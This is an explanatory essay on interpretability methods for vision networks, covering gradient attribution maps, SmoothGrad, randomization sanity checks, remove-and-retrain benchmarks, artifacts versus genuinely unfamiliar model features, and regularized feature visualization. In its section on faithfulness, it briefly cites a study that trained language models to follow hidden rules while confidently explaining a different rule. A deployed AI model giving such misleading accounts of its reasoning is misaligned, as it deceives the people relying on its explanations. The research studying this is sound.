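# Telling Method Artifacts from Unfamiliar Model Cognition in Interpretability

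## What a strange explanation can mean

Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained model gets from its input to its output. This is hard for neural networks because nobody writes the procedure they follow. It emerges from training on large amounts of data. Researchers have therefore built tools that extract explanations from the trained model, usually as pictures, labels or scores. Many of these explanations make sense at a glance. Others look like garbage, and it can be hard to tell whether the tool is at fault, the model has a defect, or the model is doing something sensible that people have no word for.

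Suppose an image classifier, a network that assigns photographs to a fixed set of classes, correctly labels a picture of a gazelle. To see which pixels mattered, a researcher computes a heat map, in which brighter pixels had more influence on the gazelle score. The map shows scattered bright dots, some on the gazelle and many elsewhere, although one would expect it to highlight the animal, or at least its horns. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) printed such a map for the gazelle class and said that nobody could tell in advance whether the dots reflected how networks really classify images or had a more superficial cause. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described the matter as uncertain.

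### Networks and the tools for looking inside them

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An image enters as a list of numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel, and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and they change with the input. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

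The gazelle map is a gradient, a list of slopes giving the rate at which the gazelle score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. If x is the image and S_c(x) is the score for class c, the map is M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x. It measures sensitivity only near this one photograph, though most people read more into it.

"Feature" is the most ambiguous of these terms. It can mean a property of the input, such as stripes, or the variable inside the network that tracks the stripes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features in the second sense to subatomic particles. These features generally do not coincide with single neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them and then look for evidence.

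The gazelle heat map is an attribution map, a picture that scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. In feature visualization, the researcher starts with a part of the network and adjusts an image step by step until that part responds strongly. The resulting synthetic image may not resemble anything real. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.

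A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually name each dictionary entry, called a latent, after the inputs that activate it most. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) objects that such a name only records where the latent shows up. The name doesn't establish what the latent does in the computation.

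An intervention changes an activation inside the network to measure the effect on the output. In activation patching, the new value comes from a run on a different input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes an example with a network that classifies sounds. The researchers patched its feed-forward modules (a standard part of each layer) one at a time and tracked the scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain" to find which modules caused the vacuum cleaner label.

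Probes and interventions test different things, and people often confuse them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it hurts performance. And misrepresentation must be possible, so that patching in the pattern makes the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. A successful probe establishes only the first condition, and checking the other two requires an intervention.

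Each of these tools also rests on an assumption about what explanations should look like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a researcher who uses an SAE commits to the theory that features are directions in activation space and that only a few are active at once. The SAE will return a dictionary of features even if that theory is wrong for the model being studied.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

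*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it.

It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will give fluent reasons for every decision, but nothing ties those reasons to what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful account of why, and they suggest this may be the worst case. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) created such a mismatch on purpose. They fine-tuned 720 language models to make decisions by hidden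 rules and trained some of them to give confident explanations that described a completely different rule.

An explanation can also be faithful without being convincing. A printout of every multiplication the classifier performed on the gazelle photograph would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. The spray of dots might be a milder case. If the classifier does base its decision on those pixels, the map is accurate even though it looks bad.

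A person therefore cannot check an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. They also reject checking faithfulness by testing whether people perform a task better when they have the explanations. For example, a tool could highlight random content words whenever a language model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

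An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods and print the same result, so a description of one program's method would be false of the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. They define explanatory faithfulness by degree. Over a given range of inputs, an explanation is more faithful the closer its implied activations at each layer are to the model's. Jacovi and Goldberg also favor measuring faithfulness by degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and a determined critic can therefore always find an input on which it fails.

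### Where the strangeness can come from

Researchers can partly get around the ban on looking by building the data so that some of the right answer is known beforehand. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a ten-by-ten-pixel patch of random values, then trained a classifier on the result. Its accuracy barely changed. The patch could not help predict the label, but the gradient maps consistently highlighted that corner across the test images.

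So a strange map can mislead, though how often is less clear. Kim and colleagues warn that their result does not show that all the noise in such maps is irrelevant. They attribute the noise to networks failing to filter out useless input as it passes through the layers. On that account, the map's arithmetic is correct, because the score does shift slightly when those pixels change. The mistake is to infer that a pixel was important because the score is sensitive to it. The problem lies partly with the tool, or with what people expect of it, and partly with the network.

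That distinction matters throughout the subject because both the classifier and the attribution method can add patterns of their own. The classifier assigns a label to the photograph of the gazelle, and the attribution method produces a picture meant to show how the classifier did so. Correcting the attribution method won't remove patterns that came from the classifier, just as polishing a scratched screen won't remove a flare that the camera put in the photograph.

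Counting the person who reads the map as well, there are five places to look for the cause:

| Possible cause | Where the pattern arises | Does the model depend on it? | What the gazelle's dots would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method artifact | In the interpretability tool | No | By-products of the gradient calculation, while the classifier relied on the animal |
| Processing artifact | In the model, as it transforms the image | Possibly | Traces of a pattern that the layers create whenever they process a photograph like this one |
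| Shortcut | In the training data | Yes | Bits of background that happened to accompany gazelles in the training photographs |
| Unfamiliar cognition | In the subject matter itself | Yes | Parts of a real pattern that identifies gazelles and that people have no concept for |
| Misread mechanism | In the researcher's reading | Yes | Points along something ordinary, such as the edge of a horn, that nobody recognized |

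One map may contain dots of several kinds, and a shortcut may look exactly like unfamiliar cognition until someone tests the model on photographs from a different source.

Researchers should probably suspect the explanation in the last row of the table more often than they do. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied SAE latents in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and mixes information among all of them. Researchers usually interpret such a latent by looking at the patch where its activation is highest, but because of the mixing, that patch may not be what caused the activation. One latent seemed to respond to an open mouth. When Han and colleagues traced which patches drove it, they found that it needed eyes and a nose as well, and they relabeled it "roaring face". The latent wasn't alien; people had misread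 it by looking at the wrong part of the image. When Han and colleagues inserted patches into images, the ones they had traced switched latents on and off more effectively than the ones with the highest activation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use two sets to describe genuinely unfamiliar cognition: C_M, the concepts a machine uses, and C_H, the concepts people understand. Concepts in C_M but not in C_H are foreign to people, but people may be able to learn many of them with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "alien concepts" for the rest, which the model's computation depends on and nobody can translate into human terms. Nobody knows how many of these there are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters in such systems, and they say outright that they offer no argument for it. They do argue that interpretability research needs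 some version of the conjecture to be true.

### Artifacts as a third category

The idea that a model itself might produce artifacts comes from a debate about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a network. In one case, a change too small for people to notice led a network to label a photo of a panda a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. At first, many researchers assumed that the network was responding to random noise. Later experiments indicated that some of the patterns that fool networks also help to predict the labels of ordinary photographs, which moved opinion toward the view that they were real signal. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, objected that the patterns might be neither signal nor noise.

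Some patterns are artifacts, which the published version of the paper defines as "systematic, reproducible patterns in transformed signals" that arise when instruments interact with the world. They differ from noise because they recur reliably, and from ordinary signal because they are not properties of the thing being studied. A lens flare, for example, carries information about the position and strength of a light source, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner also describes having visual migraine auras during a research stay in Germany, but only when he cycled through one particular forest, probably because of sunlight flickering between the trees. The auras perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though they were not part of it.

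The example that rewards working through is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series builds up a repeating signal by adding smooth waves of higher and higher frequency. Orloff, in *Gibbs' Phenomenon*, a set of MIT lecture notes, applies it to a signal that is 0 for half of each cycle and 1 for the other half, with a sudden jump at time t = 0. Using N waves, the sum is

½ + (2/π) · [sin t + (sin 3t)/3 + … + (sin (2N−1)t)/(2N−1)].

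Just after the jump this sum should equal 1, but with N waves it rises too high and peaks at t = π/(2N). The peak value is 1.137 with one wave, 1.091 with five and 1.089 with a hundred. More waves barely lower it further, because it approaches ½ + (1/π)∫(sin t)/t dt, taken from 0 to π, which is about 1.089 instead of 1. Extra waves also move the peak toward the jump, from t = 1.57 with one wave to t = 0.016 with a hundred.

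Somebody who had only the hundred-wave curve could therefore locate the jump almost exactly but would overstate its height by about 9%. The overshoot vanishes only in the limit of infinitely many waves, which no machine can add. *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) retells a story that the physicist Albert Michelson saw these blips in the output of a mechanical calculator he had built and could not get rid of them, however carefully he checked the machine for faults. The story may be embellished, since Michelson did not mention the overshoot in his own paper about the device. Even so, an artifact of this type needs no malfunction. A thousand flawless machines would all draw the same blip, so repeating a result guards well against noise but not against an artifact of the method.

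Ripples near a sharp edge can also be real. In a metal, the density of electrons rises and falls around an impurity in waves called Friedel oscillations, which look much like the Gibbs ripples when plotted and have similar mathematics. *Gibbs Phenomenon and Friedel Oscillations* (Mystilidis, Tserkezis and Fikioris, 2026) compares the two in a simple one-dimensional case and concludes that they are different. In the Gibbs case, the ripples are the error left when a finite sum approximates a true signal. In the electron case, the number of terms is the number of filled electron states, so changing it gives a different physical system. The sum is therefore the actual density, not an approximation of it, and microscopes can image the ripples. Someone who knew the Gibbs phenomenon and dismissed every ripple as an artifact would miss a real effect.

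Buckner makes the same allowance for neural networks, using an example from color vision. Most people have three types of color-detecting cells in the eye. Many birds have four, so they can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. A researcher who dismissed those contrasts as imaginary would misunderstand why a mating display works. A network may likewise detect real patterns that people are not equipped to notice.

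The origin of a strange pattern matters more than its appearance, and the Doppler effect shows why knowing the origin is useful. The horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch because the train is moving, though a naive listener would conclude that the horn had changed its note. Once people understood the cause, they could use the shift to measure speed, as weather forecasters now do. Similarly, early image-generating networks often produced images with a faint checkerboard texture. Engineers traced the texture to the step size in the operation that enlarges the image, combined with statistical properties of the data, and then found ways to reduce it. When Buckner wrote, no such theory existed for most of the odd patterns inside classifiers.

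Buckner acknowledges that whether something counts as an artifact can depend on what one wants it for. When a Fourier series is applied to a recording of a heartbeat, the Gibbs overshoot may help someone find the timing of the beats, because it marks the sudden changes. But the same overshoot could cause a serious mistake if someone reads off the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker. Similarly, most photographers consider lens flares a nuisance, but the director J.J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film, where one fan counted 721.

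This might seem to make the whole notion subjective, but I would resist that reading only up to a point.

The sum exceeds 1 for a mathematical reason, whatever anyone's purpose is, but whether the excess does harm depends on that purpose.

Buckner proposes intervention as a test for artifacts in science, where the purpose is often control. A migraine aura fails the test because medicine that stops it changes nothing in the forest. His other example is protein folding, where networks may rely on complicated "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole molecule. If chemists could act on such a fingerprint and get the fold they intended, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is not just an artifact. He concedes that the test may be too strict for some sciences, which have to settle for patterns that hold across many situations.

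Buckner therefore sorts the features that networks learn in three steps. The first separates features that reliably predict something from those that do not, which researchers routinely check by testing the predictions on held-out data. The second divides the predictive features into those people can make sense of and those they cannot, a division that can change as people learn. The third divides the predictive but inscrutable features into artifacts and inherent patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. This step is the hardest because both kinds of feature pass the prediction test and look like nonsense. The scheme sorts only what the model has learned, so it does not cover a dot that the attribution method created.

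### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the dots on the gazelle map show something the classifier really depends on, but the researcher mistakes them for an artifact of the method. The researcher would naturally clean up the map, by averaging or by cutting off the weaker values, until the animal stands out. The map then looks right, but the classifier hasn't changed. If it relies on a cue that will be missing from next year's photographs, the cleaning has removed the only visible warning. In the courtroom that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a tidy explanation like this could help keep a biased prediction in use.

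The opposite mistake is to publish an artifact as a discovery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper reports that attribution, probing, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *LLMs Explain't* (2026), a post-mortem on two failed attempts to explain transformer models, found that much of the methods' output came from structural properties of the models and datasets, such as sparsity and the way points cluster. Without careful controls, those results could have been mistaken for evidence that the models understood meaning.

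## Why attribution maps look noisy, and what smoothing removes

The dots on the gazelle map come from a fixed calculation, and doing that calculation on a tiny network shows one way they could arise. Software first runs the photograph through the classifier and stores every activation. Then it works backward from the gazelle score to the pixels, finding a slope for each activation at each layer, which is how much the score would change per unit of change in that activation. To carry a slope back across a weight, it multiplies the slope by that weight. If a unit's sum was negative, the network replaced it with zero (the ReLU rule), and the slope through that unit is zero because a small change to the sum wouldn't change the unit's output.

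A small network has two input pixels, p = 4 and q = 1, and two units. Unit A computes p − 2q, unit B computes q − 3, and both replace negative results with zero. The score is 5A + 7B, so with A at 2 and B at 0, it is 10. The attribution map shows the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. B is off and contributes nothing to the map, so the slopes are 5 times A's weights of 1 and −2, which gives 5 for p and −10 for q. Raising q to 1.99 leaves the map unchanged, but at q = 2.01 A is off too and both slopes are zero, even though the score has only fallen from 0.1 to 0 between those two points.

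Real classifiers have a vast number of these switches. They also take in three color values per pixel, so researchers have to decide how to turn the slopes into brightness. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, by ignoring the signs of the slopes. The slopes for a ball can change sign depending on whether it is darker or brighter than its background. The team also capped the largest values, because a few pixels can have such steep slopes that the rest of the map comes out almost black. Part of what a reader sees therefore depends on choices researchers make after calculating the slopes.

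### What averaging does to the slopes

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. To check, they gradually added a faint random pattern to one photograph. The picture looked the same throughout and the network kept labeling it correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed a great deal, even compared with the largest slope in the map.

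If slopes jump about like that, an average over nearby images might be more informative than the value at one exact image. The method called SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) · [M_c(x + ε₁) + M_c(x + ε₂) + … + M_c(x + ε_n)]

Each ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change when they averaged more than 50 noisy copies.

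The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) shows what the averaging removes. Plotted from 0 to 1, it looks like a straight line with slope 1, and f(1) is about 1.008. But its slope at x is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings from 11 to −9 within a distance of about 0.003. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the cosine term by e^(−(1000σ)²/2). With σ = 0.01, that factor is e^(−50), so the ripple disappears and the average slope is 1. With σ = 0.001, the factor is 0.61, and the averaged slope still swings between about −5 and 7. At σ = 0.01, an average over 50 noisy copies typically misses the true average by about 1, and getting within 0.1 takes around 5,000 copies.

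Whether the ripple is an artifact depends on the question being asked. If x moves by 1, f moves by about 1, so a prediction based on the slope of 11 at x = 0 would be badly wrong. If x moves by only 0.003, the ripple can shift f by 0.02, while the straight part shifts it by 0.003. Predicting how the score would change if the gazelle lost its horns therefore requires something like the smoothed slope. But the ripple matters if we want to know whether an attacker could change the score with an invisible change to the image, and networks trained to withstand such attacks have much cleaner gradient maps.

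There has been some confusion about what SmoothGrad does. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, concluded that it doesn't smooth the gradient at all, because its output equals the ordinary gradient plus a series of terms in higher derivatives. For one variable, the series is

f′(x) + (σ²/2) · f⁽³⁾(x) + (σ⁴/8) · f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

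In the ripple example, however, the extra terms together cancel the ripple exactly. The series is the Gaussian average written in another form, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Seo and colleagues also showed, more usefully, that VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average, does not depend on the ordinary gradient. It measures only how much the slope varies, so for the ripple function it returns about 50 whether the straight part has a slope of 1 or 5.

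Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for 200 photographs and found the smoothed ones more coherent, which they offered as evidence that smoothing helps. They had no correct maps to check these against, so they tested only how plausible the maps looked, which leaves open whether the smoothed maps are more faithful to the model.

### Pooling layers and unfiltered features

Some of the speckle can be traced to the network's design. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of each map consists of high frequencies, meaning detail that alternates from one pixel to the next, such as dots and checkerboards. Gradient-based maps contained more of it than maps from methods that only cover up parts of the image and measure how the score changes. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer.

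A max-pooling layer shrinks its input by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest value and the other positions get zero, which leaves a pattern of isolated points. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the block, and the jumps shrank when Muzellec and colleagues substituted it. They also found much the same trend in an untrained ResNet50 as in the trained one. An untrained network has learned nothing about images, so part of the speckle must come from the architecture.

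As with the ripple, the gradient map is accurate for tiny changes but misleading for big ones. Max-pooling also operates when the network classifies the photograph, so a value that isn't the largest in its block has no effect on the score until some change makes it the largest.

Kim and colleagues, who think the noise comes from features the network fails to filter out, also compared how much of each method's attribution fell on their uninformative corner patch. Most methods put a nontrivial share there, except DeepLIFT, an existing method, and Rectified Gradient, their own. For this comparison they used the same patch in every image, so training gave the network little reason to become insensitive to changes in it. A nonzero gradient there measures how the output would respond to a small change in the patch, which the network never saw during training.

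In another experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified photographs and switched off activations inside the network a few at a time. Switching off activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead more than switching off those in the background. The network still appeared to pass both kinds along about as readily, though they judged this by eye. They also found that small background slopes grew as the calculation multiplied them layer by layer back to the pixels.

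Rectified Gradient therefore drops weak contributions at every layer. In the paper's main examples, it drops everything below the 98th percentile. The resulting map will look cleaner regardless of what the network relies on, so its appearance can't confirm the paper's explanation of the noise. Some dots may still mark fine detail that the classifier uses, and the paper's caveat about its patch result allows for this.

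Saturation could explain why the horns are missing from a map, but not why there are dots in the grass. Once the horns have pushed the gazelle score close to its maximum, a small change to them barely affects the score, so the gradient there is small even though the horns mattered. Integrated Gradients, a popular method designed for this problem, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

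### Removing the highlighted pixels

Muzellec and colleagues filtered out the high frequencies to see whether the maps improved. They scored each map by adding pixels to a blank image, most important first, and by removing pixels from the full image in the same order. With a good map, the network's confidence should rise quickly as pixels are added and fall quickly as they are removed. Filtering raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28 and SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37, but VarGrad's went from 0.36 to 0.35. The best method overall, RISE, scored 0.41 and doesn't use gradients.

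They also found that the filtered gradient predicted the network's response to a slightly altered image almost as well as the full gradient, which suggests that the fine detail carried little information. This is probably their best evidence. The improved scores are less convincing because the researchers chose the filter's cut-off to maximize that same score, although on different photographs. A second measure of fidelity barely changed. The filter also made less difference for vision transformers, so another mechanism may be involved there.

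A more basic weakness of these scores is that an image with holes in it is unlike the images the network was trained on. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) points out that removing pixels creates fine patterns that tend to ruin a network's performance wherever they are in the image. The paper therefore compares each map with maps that the same method made for other images, so that the holes have a similar texture in both cases.

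A remedy that takes more computation is to retrain the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with a constant color, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. A better map should make accuracy fall further. They call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed at random, the original network's accuracy was 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on intact images.

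That sets a bar for attribution methods, and the plain gradient did not clear it. Removing the 90% of ImageNet pixels that it ranked highest left accuracy at 66.75%, so random choice did more damage. The same thing happened on two smaller collections, one of bird photographs and one of food:

| How the researchers chose the 90% of pixels to remove | Accuracy on Birdsnap (%) | Accuracy on Food 101 (%) |
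|---|---|---|
| No removal | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| At random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

In the SmoothGrad row, the retrained networks do almost as well as before, even after nine tenths of each picture is removed, starting with the pixels SmoothGrad ranks highest. This may be partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the unsquared maps by signed value. The pixels left over were therefore the ones with the most negative slopes, which can matter as much as the positive ones. But squaring a single map, which removes the sign, raised the simple methods only slightly above random choice.

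SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, did far better, bringing ImageNet accuracy down to 11.09%. The ripple function suggests why. SmoothGrad returns 1 there, while SmoothGrad-Squared returns 51, of which 50 comes from the ripple. The two methods that scored best on the benchmark both keep the size of the fluctuations, while SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations away. Taken at face value, the table means that the fluctuations locate important pixels much better than the smooth slope does.

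In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran the benchmark on bird photographs, choosing which pixels to remove at random instead of with an attribution method. Accuracy was 71% after they removed half the pixels one by one, but 28% after they removed a rectangle of the same area. Neighboring pixels largely duplicate each other, so most of the information survives when the removed pixels are scattered but not when they form a solid block. A speckled map will therefore tend to score badly even if its dots are in the right places.

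Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from a range of methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Across methods, the roughness of a map accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in the score, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects.

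Song and colleagues also give a two-pixel example in which the benchmark fails. Suppose the correct label always equals pixel 1, and pixel 2 is irrelevant. One map marks whichever pixel the model treats as important, which is sometimes pixel 2. Another always marks pixel 1, regardless of what the model does. The second map contains no information about the model, but it scores better because removing pixel 1 always removes the information about the label. The benchmark measures where the data hold information about the label, and a model may well use something else.

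### Maps that look right because they ignore the model

An edge detector outlines sharp changes in an image's brightness. Run on the gazelle photograph, it would draw the animal's outline and horns. The result would make a far more convincing explanation than the scattered dots, even though it would be the same whichever classifier was being explained.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some attribution methods come close to this. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, working from the output toward the input, and compared the maps before and after. In their second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized the wrong labels with over 95% accuracy. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

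Randomizing the weights changed the plain gradient maps. It also changed the maps from Grad-CAM, which are coarse because the method uses only the slopes at the last convolutional layer. It hardly changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes at every ReLU unit on the way back and produces crisp, attractive images. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation maps somewhat, but they still traced the handwritten digit, and an unsuspecting analyst would have accepted them.

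Integrated Gradients fell in between. Adebayo and colleagues could still see a bird in its maps after they randomized several blocks of the network, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values and the photograph stays visible in the maps. But the signs of the map values were scrambled almost as soon as randomization began, and a viewer who sees only brightness would miss this.

Adebayo and colleagues also explained why the attribution map of a network with random weights can still trace edges. Consider a single layer that applies one three-by-three filter everywhere, followed by ReLU and a sum. The slope of the sum at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. In a patch of even color, these units tend to be on or off together, so neighboring pixels get the same slope. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes and the slope changes with it, so the photograph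 and the architecture produce an outline without any training.

After the noisy map passed the tests and the cleaner-looking one failed, critics soon asked whether the tests had been fair to both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observed that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A correct map for a trained network and a reasonable map for an untrained one would therefore both highlight the digit, and their similarity would not be due to a flaw in the method.

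Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps for trained and untrained networks ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for an untrained one, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that tests comparing trained and untrained networks may be too weak to rank methods. Their result shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But the original warning still applies to ordinary photographs of a single object, where its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

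The more awkward criticism is that the gradient's speckle helps it pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two pictures look and one of those that Adebayo and colleagues used. It is close to zero for two maps of unrelated random noise, so a method that ignored the model and printed fresh noise each time would get an excellent result. The gradient benefits in the same way because its speckle statistically resembles noise.

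Binder and colleagues also showed that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behavior in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers can't use it, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomization. In ResNet-34, which has connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomizing one layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should stay similar there too. They also covered up image regions to see which ones affected the score, and Guided Backpropagation was clearly better than the plain gradient at identifying those regions.

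### How researchers use these tests now

Researchers still run the randomization test, but with more caution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such checks necessary but not sufficient in its 2026 taxonomy. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic because the test has known shortcomings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the test but drops structural similarity, citing Binder and colleagues.

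An explanation map can pass or fail a randomization test depending on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer with a built-in explanation map. After the researchers randomized all its weights, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, where 1 means that the two are identical up to scale. The map seems to fail by this measure, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 10.9% between the two maps, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values all have high cosine similarity, so a high score is weak evidence that they highlight the same places.

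Smoothing remains common. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, for example, averages over about 50 noisy copies to remove speckle and make its maps easier to interpret.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, found that SmoothGrad pointed to diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM did. But when the researchers randomized the classifier's final layer, the SmoothGrad maps kept a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. When they also randomized the last feature block, SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81. The paper concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, and advises caution about its success at finding the spots. By Binder and colleagues' argument, the maps may instead have depended on features that the earlier layers had learned, since SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20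 and 0.32 once the randomization reached those layers.

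## How synthesized images are made to look natural

An attribution map concerns a network's response to one photograph. Feature visualization builds an image from scratch to show what a part of a network responds to in general. Software starts with an image of random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect a chosen unit's activation, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) runs for 2,560 steps.

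Olah and colleagues argue that optimizing an image separates the things that cause a unit's activation from the things that merely accompany them. Searching the training photographs for those that activate the unit most would be simpler, but if the unit responds to fur, those photographs will also contain eyes, ears and lawns, and a viewer can't tell which feature activates the unit.

Unfortunately, the plain version of the method doesn't work. The result is an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns, which activates the unit strongly and looks like nothing. After enough steps, some of what the unit detects in real photographs tends to appear as well, but the fine patterns still dominate. Researchers therefore search for the image x that maximizes

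a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The picture then depends on the researcher's choice of R as well as on the network.

### What each constraint removes

The most direct constraint penalizes high frequencies. The software can add up the differences between neighboring pixels and subtract the total from the objective, or it can blur the image slightly at every step. *SALVE* (2025) still uses a penalty of this kind, now to visualize the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

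A small calculation shows what such a penalty can hide. Suppose an image consists of coarse stripes, with one cycle across the picture, and fine stripes, with ten. Their strengths are a₁ and a₁₀, and the unit's activation is a₁ + 5a₁₀, so it is five times as sensitive to the fine stripes. If the penalty grows with the square of the frequency, the objective is

a₁ + 5a₁₀ − (λ/2)(a₁² + 100a₁₀²).

The maximum is at a₁ = 1/λ and a₁₀ = 0.05/λ. The coarse stripes in the picture are therefore 20 times as strong as the fine ones, and anyone looking at it would wrongly conclude that the unit prefers coarse stripes. Olah and colleagues note that in real images these penalties suppress edges along with the noise. A filter that blurs everything except edges helps a little.

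Another approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. Only patterns that keep activating the unit despite these changes can build up, much as SmoothGrad keeps only the slopes that persist under added noise. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again. This removes patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the pixel grid, even if the unit really does depend on that alignment.

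The strongest constraint is a learned prior. The software searches only among images produced by a second network, which was trained to generate realistic images. The results are the most photorealistic, but it is unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. For example, the picture for a unit that responds only to beaks might show a whole bird because the generator never produces a beak alone.

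Newer methods have the same difficulty in other forms. Some search for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, produce a strongly activating picture. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that using a prompt loses information, especially for units inside the network, and that hand-designed penalties can add their own biases. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside diffusion models. It starts the search from an image generated with the feature turned up instead of from noise, so the final picture may keep parts of the starting image.

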